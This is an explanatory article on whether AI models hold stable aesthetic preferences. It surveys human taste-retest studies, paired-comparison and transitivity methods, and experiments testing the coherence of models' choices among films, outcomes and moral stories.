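# Do language and image models hold stable aesthetic preferences, and do those preferences steer what they do?

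## What a stable aesthetic preference would be

An aesthetic preference is a tendency to favour one object over another for how it looks, sounds or reads rather than for its usefulness. Psychologists have measured such preferences in people since the 1870s, mostly by showing them shapes, colours or pictures and asking which they like. Researchers now put similar questions to AI models, but it is difficult to work out what produces the models' answers.

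### Three readings of one answer

In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight language models, "Which of these two films do you prefer?" The prompt then gives two titles with their years and an instruction to reply only with the letter A or B. A language model is a program that developers train on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given the question, it computes how probable each continuation is and produces one. For example, a model might be given *Yojimbo*, Akira Kurosawa's 1961 samurai film, and *Cars 2*, the 2011 animated sequel, and produce the letter for *Yojimbo*.

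Perhaps the model has its own ordering, formed in training, that puts *Yojimbo* above *Cars 2*. If so, the same ranking will show up in its answers to other questions about the two films.

Perhaps the model has predicted what people like. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby, whom Nguyen (2026) quotes in *Why We Like Things*, points out that language models already take in human judgements of taste, from literary criticism to the scores that people give to a model's answers. Such scores usually come in during post-training, which follows the main training and shapes how a model answers and behaves. A model trained on these judgements could pick *Yojimbo* simply because critics would.

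The format of the question could also explain the answer. In a forced choice, the model must pick one of two options, so it gives a letter even if it has no preference. It might pick A only because A came first, which researchers call position bias. Shu and colleagues (2024), whom Jee and Shaw cite, found that swapping the order of the answer options, or negating a statement, made models' answers less consistent. Researchers still use forced choice because post-training often teaches models to politely decline to take sides on open questions about taste, and forced choice doesn't allow that answer.

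Experiments can partly distinguish these readings. Jee and Shaw shuffled which film came first on every query to control for position. They also had four of the models go through the films again, this time choosing which to recommend to a general audience. The resulting rankings correlated at only about 0.26 to 0.31 with those from the preference question, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Three wordings of the preference question ("prefer", "like more", "closer to your taste") agreed with one another at about 0.85. So the models' answers to the preference question are not simply estimates of what a broad public would enjoy, though they might still be estimates of what critics admire.

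An aesthetic judgement is a verdict on how good or beautiful something is, and it can differ from what the judge prefers. Many people will say that *Yojimbo* is a better film than *Cars 2* and still choose to watch *Cars 2*. Asking a model which of two works is better is likewise different from asking which it prefers, and experimenters do not always keep to one question.

### The systems that give the answers

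A language model's training data includes text about *Yojimbo* but not the film itself, so its answers about the film may reflect only the film's reputation. A vision-language model takes both images and text as input and answers in text, so an experimenter can show it the object being judged.

An image generator produces pictures from a text description. It doesn't answer questions about taste, so any aesthetic leaning it has can only appear in details the description leaves open. If the description is just "a house", for example, the generator still has to draw the house in some style.

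Developers train a reward model to predict human ratings, then use it to score another model's outputs during training. Its scores are predictions of human taste by design. The interesting questions are whose ratings it learned from and what happens to a generator trained to score well on it.

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as browsing the web, buying products or writing software. An experimenter can watch what an agent picks without asking about its taste.

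### Choice, production and use

The systematic study of aesthetic preference began with Gustav Fechner, the German scientist who had earlier founded psychophysics, the measurement of how sensation depends on its physical cause. He published his two-volume *Vorschule der Aesthetik* in 1876. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Aesthetics* explains that Fechner called his approach an aesthetics "from below" because he collected individual cases of people liking and disliking things and inferred general laws from them. Philosophers had tended to start from general laws and work down.

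Fechner had three methods. In the method of choice, people pick the object they like best from a set. In the method of production, they make or adjust an object until it pleases them. The method of use measures the things people already have around them. Evidence about models falls into much the same order, which the cases below roughly follow: what models choose, what they make, and what they do when they have a task and some freedom in how to carry it out. The third match is the loosest, because Fechner measured finished objects in ordinary use, while an agent's purchases are closer to a person's shopping.

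Fechner's best-known experiment used the method of choice. He showed participants rectangles of different proportions, and they most often chose the one with sides in the golden ratio, 1 to 1.618. Fechner distrusted the result. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reported that a group of manual workers liked the square equally well, and he worried that people were responding to the rectangles' resemblance to familiar things such as envelopes and books. Later research also casts doubt on the preference; *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) finds little evidence for it. Fechner's worry applies with more force to a language model choosing between film titles, because a title and a year offer almost nothing except associations, whereas a rectangle has a visible shape to judge.

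### Four claims

"The model has stable aesthetic preferences" can mean several things of very different strength.

Stability can mean that a model answers with the same letter when asked the same question again. Users can set a language model to produce its most probable continuation every time, as Jee and Shaw did, and the same prompt will then nearly always produce the same letter. This kind of repetition alone therefore doesn't show that the model has a preference.

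A stronger claim is that a model's answers fit a single ranking. A model could give the same answers every time and still choose *Yojimbo* over *Cars 2*, *Cars 2* over *The Godfather*, and *The Godfather* over *Yojimbo*, which no ranking allows. Preferences without such cycles are called transitive, and there are tests for how far a set of choices departs from transitivity. These tests are uninformative for some systems, such as a reward model that gives each picture a single score, because choices based on those scores are always transitive.

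A still stronger claim is that the ordering stays the same when the context changes. The experimenter might replace "prefer" with "like more", ask in another language, or put the question at the end of a long conversation about tax. This consistency is most of what "stable" means, because a preference that disappears when the question is paraphrased is an effect of the wording.

The last claim is that the preference affects behaviour when nobody has asked about taste. Economists separate stated preference, what a chooser says it prefers, from revealed preference, what its choices imply it prefers. A model might name *Yojimbo* as its favourite film every time it is asked, then fill a film club's programme with animated sequels. An agent could also reliably buy whichever product has the more attractive photograph, yet give inconsistent answers to direct questions about photographs. An orderly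 ranking and an influence on action therefore need separate evidence.

All four claims concern behaviour. None of them requires the model to experience anything or take pleasure in a picture, and confirming all four would not show whether it does. Jee and Shaw likewise treat what they measured as regularities in output.

### How stable people are

It would be unfair to require models' aesthetic preferences to be more stable than people's, which are less stable than people suppose. In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017) had 76 people aged 3 to 99 rank four sets of eight pictures from least to most favourite. The sets were painted landscapes, photographs of landscapes, painted portraits and photographs of faces. Fourteen days later the participants ranked them again, without having known that they would repeat the task.

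The measure was the average number of places a picture moved. An identical order scores 0 and a complete reversal scores 4. Two random orders of eight pictures differ by about 2.6 places per picture.

| Group | People | Average move per picture, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 3–6 | 13 | 2.1 |
| Ages 7–9 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Ages 11–16 | 11 | 1.3 |
| Undergraduates, 20–22 | 16 | 1.1 |
| Adults, 30 and over | 12 | 1.2 |
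| Older adults, average age 74 | 15 | 1.7 |
| Random ordering | – | 2.6 |

Every group was more consistent than chance would predict. But even the undergraduates, who were the most consistent, moved each picture by about one place in their rankings over two weeks. The results contradicted the common belief that tastes become more fixed with age. The groups were small, and the older adults lived in Austria while everyone else lived in the United States, so the differences between age groups are less reliable than the overall level of consistency.

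Pugach and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.27 between the two sessions, which is hard to reconcile with the table. A correlation that low would suggest almost no stability, but when eight pictures move by 1.4 places on average, as they did across the whole sample, the correlation is ordinarily near 0.6. The researchers preferred the count of places as the exact measure, and it is the safer figure to use.

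A value around 0.6 or 0.7 would also fit better with other retests. Johannes Hönekopp (2006) had students rate the attractiveness of faces twice, a week apart, and found a correlation of 0.74. McManus and colleagues (2010) followed nine adults' preferences among simple geometric shapes over about five months and found correlations of 0.6 to 0.7. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) reports that ratings by 95 women in Vienna correlated across one week at 0.80 for faces and 0.71 for abstract paintings. The choice of pictures probably matters. The Vienna experimenters chose pictures that ranged widely from liked to disliked, which are easier to rate consistently than eight rather similar portraits.

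Memory seems to explain only a little of this. In the 76-person experiment, people who recognised more of the old pictures had somewhat steadier preferences. But earlier work reviewed by Pugach and colleagues found that people with Alzheimer's-related dementia had preferences about as stable as those of healthy people the same age, despite much worse memory for the pictures. This makes it a little less strange to compare people with models, since a model that starts each query afresh has no access to its last answer.

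Another result from the same experiment concerns changes of context. The photographs showed the same sitters and places as the paintings, so each person in effect ranked the same subjects twice in one session, once in each medium. The two orders differed by about 2.0 places per picture for landscapes and 2.4 for portraits, and the portrait figure is only slightly lower than random shuffling would give. A painting and a photograph of the same person are arguably different objects that need not rank the same, but that defence would also apply to a model whose ranking shifts when a description replaces a picture.

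A person's moods and experiences change over two weeks, but a model stays the same unless its developers change it. The nearest counterpart to retesting a person is therefore to change the wording or context of the question put to the model. A model that repeats its answer 99 times in 100 to an identical prompt has not been shown to have more stable preferences than a person who scores 0.7 on a retest after a week.

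### Shared and private taste

How much do people agree with one another? This matters for models because a prediction of human taste needs a common taste to predict.

Hönekopp devised a way to measure how much of taste is private, which Leder and colleagues adopted. Every participant rates every picture twice. Shared taste is the variation in ratings that arises because people generally rate some pictures higher than others. Private taste is the variation specific to how a particular person rates a particular picture, provided it recurs in the second session. Variation that doesn't recur counts as error, so the method requires a retest. The private share is private variation divided by the sum of private and shared variation. In the Vienna experiment, it was 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460), or 0.74, for abstract paintings and 0.36 for faces. If private taste also includes some people's habit of rating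 everything highly, the shares rise to 0.79 and 0.44. Hönekopp had earlier found a share of about half for faces.

How much people agree in their taste depends heavily on the kind of object. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared faces, landscapes, architecture and art. Chamberlain puts agreement between people at 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. Individuals were about equally consistent with themselves in all four domains, so the low figure for art reflects real differences between people rather than careless answering. Participants rated the pictures and could also press keys rapidly to keep a favourite on the screen longer, which measured what they would work to see. *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018) reports that agreement was highest for faces on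 both measures, followed by landscapes.

The Vienna experiment also provides the closest human parallel to the puzzle about *Yojimbo*. Leder and colleagues told half of the participants to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as other people would. For faces, the average ratings from the two halves correlated at 0.98, so nobody could tell from the order alone whether a group had rated for itself or for others. For abstract paintings, the correlation was 0.64. People gave higher ratings on behalf of others, with faces averaging 3.79 on a seven-point scale, against 2.97 when people rated for themselves.

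A model that ranks faces in the same order as people do on average might likewise be expressing its own preference or predicting theirs, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone. Abstract art makes a better test because there is much less common opinion to predict. If a model ranked abstract paintings in the same order across many changes of wording, and that order differed from the human average, it would be a better candidate for having its own taste. The order might still reflect the tastes of the particular people whose ratings were used to train it.

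## How consistency and transitivity are measured

To test whether a model's preferences fit a single ranking, an experimenter has to ask it to choose between many pairs from the same set, such as *Yojimbo* and *Cars 2* from a set of films, and count the combinations of choices that no ranking allows. Psychologists and statisticians developed the methods for this between the 1920s and the 1950s to study human choices. Most of these methods carry over to language models, but some of the controls have to change.

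### From choices to a scale

The basic method is paired comparison. The experimenter fixes a set of objects and shows the chooser every possible pair, one at a time, with the question "Which do you prefer?" A set of n objects makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 200 films in Jee and Shaw's experiment make 19,900. If the experimenter asks about each pair several times, the result is a table of percentages. For example, the chooser might prefer a picture of a harbour to one of an orchard in 70% of trials.

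The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to turn such percentages into a scale in 1927. He supposed that each object has a value for the chooser, that this value varies from one occasion to the next, and that the chooser picks whichever object has the higher value at that moment. If the values follow bell curves and vary independently, the chance that the chooser picks x over y is:

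P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here μ(x) is the average value of x, and σ²(x) is its variance, which measures how widely the value varies around that average. Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below that number. Suppose the harbour averages 1, the orchard averages 0, and each has a variance of 1. The number in brackets is then 1/√2, or 0.71, and the harbour wins 76% of the time. If both variances rise to 9 and the averages stay the same, the harbour wins only 59% of the time.

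Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula in 1952:

P(x over y) = p(x) / (p(x) + p(y))

Each object has one positive number, its strength p. A picture with strength 3 beats a picture with strength 1 in three trials out of four. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 would predict the same choices. There is no separate parameter for how much an object's value varies.

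Researchers fit both formulas by searching for the values or strengths that make the observed choices most likely. This always produces a ranking, even if the chooser flipped a coin for every pair, so a ranked list of a model's favourite pictures is not evidence that the model ranks pictures. The evidence comes from how well the fitted numbers predict choices that the researcher left out of the fitting.

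Bradley–Terry strengths are also hard to estimate when a chooser is too consistent. If one picture wins every trial, raising its strength always improves the fit, so no finite value is best. Language models often choose this decisively, so researchers have to limit the strengths in some way. The order of the pictures may then be reliable while the distances between them partly depend on the chosen limit.

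### Circular triads

A more direct check is to look for cycles in the choices themselves. The smallest cycle is a circular triad, in which the chooser picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Comparing three objects in pairs can produce eight patterns of winners, two of them circular, so someone choosing by coin flip would produce a circular triad in a quarter of sets of three, on average.

Suppose a model compares five pictures once each, with these results:

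| Picture | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | orchard, bridge, market, staircase | 4 |
| Orchard | bridge, staircase | 2 |
| Bridge | market, staircase | 2 |
| Market | orchard, staircase | 2 |
| Staircase | none | 0 |

The harbour clearly ranks first and the staircase last. The other three form a cycle: the orchard is preferred to the bridge, the bridge to the market, and the market to the orchard.

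With more pictures, finding circular triads by eye is impractical, but each picture's number of wins is enough to count them. In any triad that isn't circular, exactly one picture beats the other two. A picture with *a* wins beats both others in *a*(*a* − 1)/2 triads. The harbour therefore accounts for six triads, the orchard, bridge and market for one each, and the staircase for none, for a total of nine non-circular triads. Five pictures form ten triads, so one must be circular.

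Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, turned this count into a score called the coefficient of consistence. It is 1 minus the ratio of circular triads to the largest number possible. For n items, that maximum is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. With five pictures the maximum is 5, so one circular triad gives a coefficient of 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

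A coefficient of 0.8 is weak evidence against random choice when there are only five pictures. Random choices among five pictures produce 2.5 circular triads on average, for an average coefficient of 0.5. About 23% of the time they produce at most one circular triad, which gives a coefficient of 0.8 or higher. About 12% of the time they produce a perfect ranking, because 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers contain no circular triads. Five pictures are therefore too few to rule out random choice at the usual 5% standard, even when the answers form a perfect ranking.

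Larger sets are much more informative. Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* lists how many circular triads a researcher can accept at that standard. The limit is 3 for seven items, where random choices average 8.75, and 13 for nine items, where they average 21. With 200 films there are 1,313,400 triads, and random choices would give an average coefficient of about 0.01. A coefficient of 0.5 would therefore indicate considerable order for 200 films, even though it would mean nothing for five pictures.

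Iida describes two uses of the test for circles, which start from opposite assumptions. In sensory testing, where people compare things such as flavours, the researcher assumes that the items have an order and checks whether the judge can detect it. In business decisions, the analyst assumes that the judge is competent and checks whether the items have an order. Neither assumption is safe when a language model compares pictures, so a low score could be due to the model or to the pictures.

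Kendall and Babington Smith gave three reasons why a competent judge might produce circles. Some items may be too close to tell apart, the property may not lie on a single line from less to more, or several influences may be at work at once. All three are plausible for taste. For example, a person might judge pictures on colour, composition and subject, and pick whichever wins on two of the three. From best to worst, they rank the pictures orchard, bridge, market on colour; bridge, market, orchard on composition; and market, orchard, bridge on subject. They will choose the orchard over the bridge, the bridge over the market, and the market over the orchard. These choices form a circle even though the person has definite tastes and applies them the same way every time.

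### Transitivity when choices vary

Counting circles requires one winner per pair. If a chooser doesn't always pick the same option from a pair, a researcher can count the one picked more than half the time as the winner, but this treats 51% and 99% alike. Stochastic transitivity is a family of conditions on the percentages themselves.

Suppose a model picks the harbour over the orchard in 70% of trials and the orchard over the bridge in 80%. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the model to pick the harbour over the bridge in at least 50% of trials. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%, the smaller of the two earlier figures, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the larger.

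| Harbour chosen over bridge | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | holds | holds | holds |
| 75% | holds | holds | fails |
| 60% | holds | fails | fails |
| 40% | fails | fails | fails |

The Bradley–Terry formula is stricter than any of these conditions because it predicts an exact figure. It multiplies odds, so if A is chosen over B by 7 to 3 and B over C by 8 to 2, A should be chosen over C by 56 to 6, or about 90% of the time. Choices that fit the formula always satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

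If each object has its own variance, Thurstone's formula always satisfies the moderate condition but can break the strong one. Suppose three pictures have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and the last has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5 while the others have 0.5. The first picture then beats the second 92% of the time, the second beats the third 58% of the time, and the first beats the third 65% of the time. These rates satisfy the moderate condition but break the strong one.

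A chooser might also have several rankings and draw on a different one each time. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people could plausibly behave like this. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested for this separately, because a model can draw on a mixture of rankings and still violate weak stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C only 40% of the time, the majority choices form a circle, yet a mixture of transitive rankings can produce those figures. Conversely, a model that always picks A over B and B over C, and picks A over C only half the time, satisfies the weak condition but can't be drawing on a mixture of rankings, because every ranking in the mixture would put A above C.

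### What changes when the chooser is a model

The order of the options is the first thing to control. If a model always picks the option labelled A, its results depend entirely on how the experimenter arranged the pairs. If the pictures come from a fixed list and the earlier one is always option A, the model will appear to have a perfectly transitive ranking that matches the order of the list. If the experimenter randomises the positions, the model's choices will look random, and a quarter of the triads will be circular. If the experimenter asks about each pair in both orders and averages the results, every pair will be a 50–50 tie.

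Most experimenters ask each question in both orders, but they disagree about what it means when the two answers conflict. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference when forced to choose. They offered GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a choice between a car and $3,000, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. So position decided the answer only when the model valued the two options about equally. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar habit but favoured "B". Across many models, averaging over both orders also made the fitted values better at predicting choices left out of the fitting.

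The car example is convincing for that case, but the same pattern would appear if the model tended to choose "A" unless it had a strong preference, with no strategy for expressing indifference. The better fit doesn't separate the two explanations, because Thurstone's formula has no parameter for position and will fit better once averaging removes its effect. The difference hardly matters for measuring taste, since the model has no dependable preference between those two options under either explanation.

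Averaging has its own risk, as Wasson and colleagues showed with moral choices. They gave five models pairs of one-sentence stories, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying exam answers, and asked which was morally worse. In each story, someone broke one of seven moral principles, which make 21 pairs. Each model judged every pair in both orders, using six sets of stories of decreasing severity, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

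| Condition | Sets of choices that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time for every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time for every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of transitive rankings | 13 |

Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of these, the model Grok ranked physical harm first of seven principles in one order and sixth in the other, and most of the other principles also moved to the opposite end of the ranking. A strong position bias would produce a similar result.

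Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, as many researchers do. On the averaged choices, four of the five models satisfied both the single-ranking condition at the 50% level and the mixture condition. Their rankings also closely resembled one another, with physical harm as the worst offence and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in their separate sets. Google's Gemini failed the mixture condition in all 12 sets but satisfied it after averaging. Mathematically, averaging can make choices satisfy the mixture condition, but it cannot make choices that already satisfy it fail.

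Averaging over stories is a reasonable way to estimate how much weight a principle carries overall, because any single story represents a principle poorly. But the average doesn't show that the model followed the averaged ranking when it chose. Human raters had also scored the physical-harm stories as more serious than the disloyalty stories in every set, so the agreement between models may partly reflect how serious the stories were. An experimenter measuring taste should likewise keep the two orders separate and report how often they disagree before averaging.

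The results of repeating a question depend on the model's temperature setting. At temperature 0, a model always gives its most probable answer, so repeats test only whether the system is deterministic. A model that gives "A" a probability of 51% will answer "A" every time, and so will a model that gives it 99%. At temperature 1, the answers follow the model's probabilities, so the first model would answer "A" in about 51% of repeats.

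Wasson and colleagues avoided repeats by reading the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" directly, which gives exact values from one query. This works only for models whose developers release these probabilities, so the team had to leave out Anthropic's Claude. It also records the answer before the model has written any reasoning, and reasoning sometimes changes the answer.

Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on the phrasing, which repeating the question can't do. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2". For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, the fitted values correlated strongly across all these variations. Experiments on names and numbers have used up to 50 wordings. *Do LLMs have stable preferences?*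 describes an experiment that also varied the format of the reply, having two models choose between tasks both in ordinary prose and in a structured data format. The experiment offered them pairs of tasks as well as single ones.

Each comparison should also begin in a fresh conversation. If a model can see that it has just chosen the harbour over the orchard, it can stay consistent by reading its earlier answers. A separate, useful test is to ask the questions after a long stretch of unrelated text. Mazeika and colleagues did this with long records of software repairs, and the fitted values barely changed.

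Any measure of consistency needs a null model, a simulated chooser without the property under test, to show what score would arise anyway. The usual null model chooses at random, and it is easy to beat. Of the 2,097,152 possible sets of answers to Wasson and colleagues' 21 pairs, only 5,040, or 0.24%, fit a ranking. The five models together satisfied the 50% condition in 36 of 60 sets, so their choices as a group were far from random, even though Wasson and colleagues rightly call the structure unstable. Mazeika and colleagues compared their correlations across wordings with those from randomly generated values, which are also easy to beat, because two rankings could do so just by both placing disasters near the bottom. A more demanding null model keeps everything about the data except the relationship under test. For pictures, an experimenter could simulate a chooser that follows only position,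 or only brightness, and see how much of the tested model's consistency it fails to explain.

### A perfect ranking without taste

A program with no taste in films can score perfectly on tests of consistency and transitivity. Suppose it always picks the film whose title comes first in the alphabet, with *The Godfather* filed under G. It chooses *Cars 2* over *The Godfather*, *The Godfather* over *Yojimbo*, and *Cars 2* over *Yojimbo*. However many films it compares, it never produces a circular triad, so its coefficient of consistence is 1. Because it also makes every choice with certainty, it satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. It gives the same answer if the experimenter swaps the options, raises the temperature, rewords the question or starts a new conversation.

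Wasson and colleagues make the same point about morality, arguing that a process with no moral content could still produce choices that fit a ranking. They also mention tests that found transitive mate choice in fruit flies and cichlid fish, so transitivity doesn't require much reflection.

To detect the alphabetical program, an experimenter has to change something about a film's listing that should make no difference to taste, such as the language of its title. *Yojimbo* is Japanese for "bodyguard". If the film were listed as *Bodyguard*, the program would move it ahead of *Cars 2*, showing that it sorts by title. The experimenter can also compare the finished ranking with simple properties of the objects, such as title length, release year or the brightness of a photograph.

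Properties related to quality are harder to deal with. If a model's ranking closely follows critics' scores, counting circular triads can't show whether the model is only repeating the critics' judgments. Consistency tests can show that a model lacks a stable ranking, but they can't identify which property a stable ranking is based on.

### The dispute over coherent values

The largest argument about consistency in language models concerns preferences in general, not taste. Mazeika and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave 23 models two descriptions at a time and required them to answer A or B for the one they would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times at temperature 1 and used both orders. They asked about only some of the pairs, using a procedure that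 picked further pairs where the current estimates were close or an outcome had appeared in few comparisons. They fitted Thurstone's formula to the answers.

Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more coherent as models became more capable. The fitted values predicted left-out choices better in larger models, and the chance that a random triad was circular fell below 1% in the largest, compared with 25% for random choices. They also trained simple statistical readouts on the models' internal activity, and in larger models these predicted the choices almost as well as the fitted values did. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

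The low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of consistent preferences than it seems, because the 500 outcomes differ so much. The list includes a kayak, a carbon tax and an asteroid strike, so most triads are easy to order, and cycles appear mainly among close options. Larger models' preferences were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data is the reason, which leaves open how far the values are specific to any one model.

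Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a harder test from outcomes on Mazeika and colleagues' list. The test assumes that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer an improved A to B. The researchers had a model write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a seven-step ladder, and kept 100 ladders after checks by people and by another model, GPT-5.5. One ladder, printed in full in MINT Lab's web summary of the work, also titled *Incoherent Values?*, is built around a person being happy for ten minutes. Its lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and its highest is happiness more intense than the person has ever felt.

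The researchers had each model choose between each of a ladder's seven steps and each of 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. They ran each pair 20 times at temperature 0, with each option first in half the runs. A coherent model should choose the ladder option at least as often when that option improves. For each ladder and fixed statement, the researchers plotted the seven win rates as a curve, then counted the curves that never fell. They tested 16 configurations of models with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off, with 3,000 curves per model.

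On average, only 59.5% of curves never fell. For example, when GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between the person's happiness and saving an alligator's life, it chose the happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6. When the models compared the steps of a ladder directly, they put them in the right order 97.3% of the time, so they could tell which step was better.

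| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, and so did Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, at 60.0%. Reasoning raised the score considerably in the GPT-5.4 family and slightly in two other models, but lowered it for GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

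Ajayi and colleagues also used a demanding null model. They fitted a formula that predicts choices from the step on the ladder and the identity of the fixed statement, then shuffled the step labels 200 times and refitted it. They scored predictions by AUC, the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a trial where the model chose the ladder option than to one where it didn't. The formula scored 91.8% with the real labels and 66.4% with the shuffled ones, so the models responded to the steps, broadly in the right direction.

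These results conflict with those of Mazeika and colleagues less than they appear to, because the two groups used different standards. A curve has six steps up, and it fails if the win rate falls at any one of them. If falls were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 8% of single steps went the wrong way, and for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning the figure would be under 4%. A fall creates a cycle only if it takes the win rate from above one half to below it. If a model chooses the happy person over the alligator 90% of the time and the happier person over the alligator 80% of the time, it still prefers both to the alligator, so it has violated moderate stochastic transitivity but not weak. Both kinds of fall contradict the Thurstonian formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which implies the moderate condition. Ajayi and colleagues also report that win rates were mostly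 near 0 or 1, so many of the falls may be large.

The pass rate is also an imperfect measure of coherence. A flat curve passes because it never falls, so a model that always saves the alligator, however happy the person gets, would have a perfect score for that comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its average curves were notably flat. With reasoning on, its choices followed the steps to a statistically significant degree in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest share of any configuration. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a version of GLM-4.5 without post-training. The researchers read that model's probabilities directly, while the other models answered with letters at temperature 0. Probabilities can show a tiny dip where the letter would stay the same, so the scoring method may explain at least part of the gap.

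Models clearly have a coarse ordering of outcomes that is far from random, but it becomes unreliable when the options are close or of very different kinds, so neither result supports the strongest claims on its side. Ajayi and colleagues' standard, that close to 100% of curves should have no fall, may also be too strict. They didn't test people on the ladders, and people would probably produce some falls too, since they shift pictures by about one place when they rank the same eight again two weeks later.

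The ladder method would need some redesign to measure taste. Ajayi and colleagues dropped the films, books and games on Mazeika and colleagues' list because those items varied the time spent on them, and more time with a film is not always better. Many aesthetic properties have the same problem. Most people would agree that blurring a photograph makes it worse, so a seven-step ladder of blur could work. But someone who likes strong colour usually likes it only up to a point, so a coherent chooser's curve on a ladder of colour could rise and then fall once. A curve that falls and then rises again would indicate incoherence.

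## Eight language models rank 200 films

Critics and ticket buyers often favour different films, and a language model's training data contains the opinions of both. Jee and Shaw chose films that would show which group's opinions a model's answers follow. For critical acclaim, they used the ranking in *Introduction to the 1,000 Greatest Films* (2024), which the website They Shoot Pictures, Don't They? compiles from critics' ballots and published lists. For commercial success, they used Box Office Mojo, which tracks ticket sales.

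The 200 films fall into three groups. The last column of the table gives the number of users who have scored a typical film in each group on IMDb, an online film database. This number is a rough measure of how much people discuss the film.

| Group | Examples | Median number of IMDb votes |
|---|---|---|
| Acclaimed hits | *The Godfather*, *Spirited Away* | about 1.2 million |
| Acclaimed-only films | *Yojimbo*, *Pather Panchali* | 26,431 |
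| Commercial-only films | *Cars 2*, *The Angry Birds Movie* | 312,582 |

Jee and Shaw gave each of eight models 20,000 forced choices, so each film appeared about 200 times per model. They used one larger and one smaller model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba.

### How orderly the choices were

Jee and Shaw first checked whether the choices were consistent enough to interpret. When they repeated identical prompts, the models' average consistency ranged from 0.959 to 1.000, which a temperature of 0 nearly guarantees. The few answers that changed mostly came from pairs in which one film was an acclaimed hit, the other was acclaimed but not a hit, and the two had similar strengths. Those are the pairs on which we would expect a chooser with a real ordering to waver.

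Repeating the whole experiment was a harder test. Rankings from separate runs correlated at 0.831 to 0.925, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest correlation, although it had answered identical prompts the same way in all 400 trials. Its ranking probably shifted because something else differed between runs, such as which film came first or which pairs came up.

The three wordings of the preference question agreed at about 0.85, roughly as closely as two runs of the same wording, so these mild changes made almost no difference. Models are not this steady on every subject. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* that seemingly unimportant changes to a question could radically alter models' choices.

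Circular triads were also uncommon. They made up 3.8 to 12.7% of triads, against 25% for random choices. Jee and Shaw calculated that the rate would be 16.1 to 19.9% if each model simply followed the strengths that the Bradley–Terry formula assigned to the films, which is higher than the rate for any of the models.

The models' choices were more orderly than the formula fitted to them predicts, because the formula treats every choice as a separate random draw. Suppose three films have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. Under the formula, the strongest beats the middle one two times in three, the middle one beats the weakest equally often, and the strongest beats the weakest four times in five. If the three choices are independent, they form a circle 17.8% of the time. A model at temperature 0 makes almost no random draws, so it produces few circles of this kind.

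The fitted strengths are fairly close together because each model makes some choices that contradict its overall ranking. The formula treats these exceptions as random, but they probably cluster. If a model undervalues *Yojimbo* against a group of similar films, *Yojimbo* loses to all of them, which creates fewer circles than beating some and losing to others. Jee and Shaw conclude that the formula understates how coherent the models are, which seems right.

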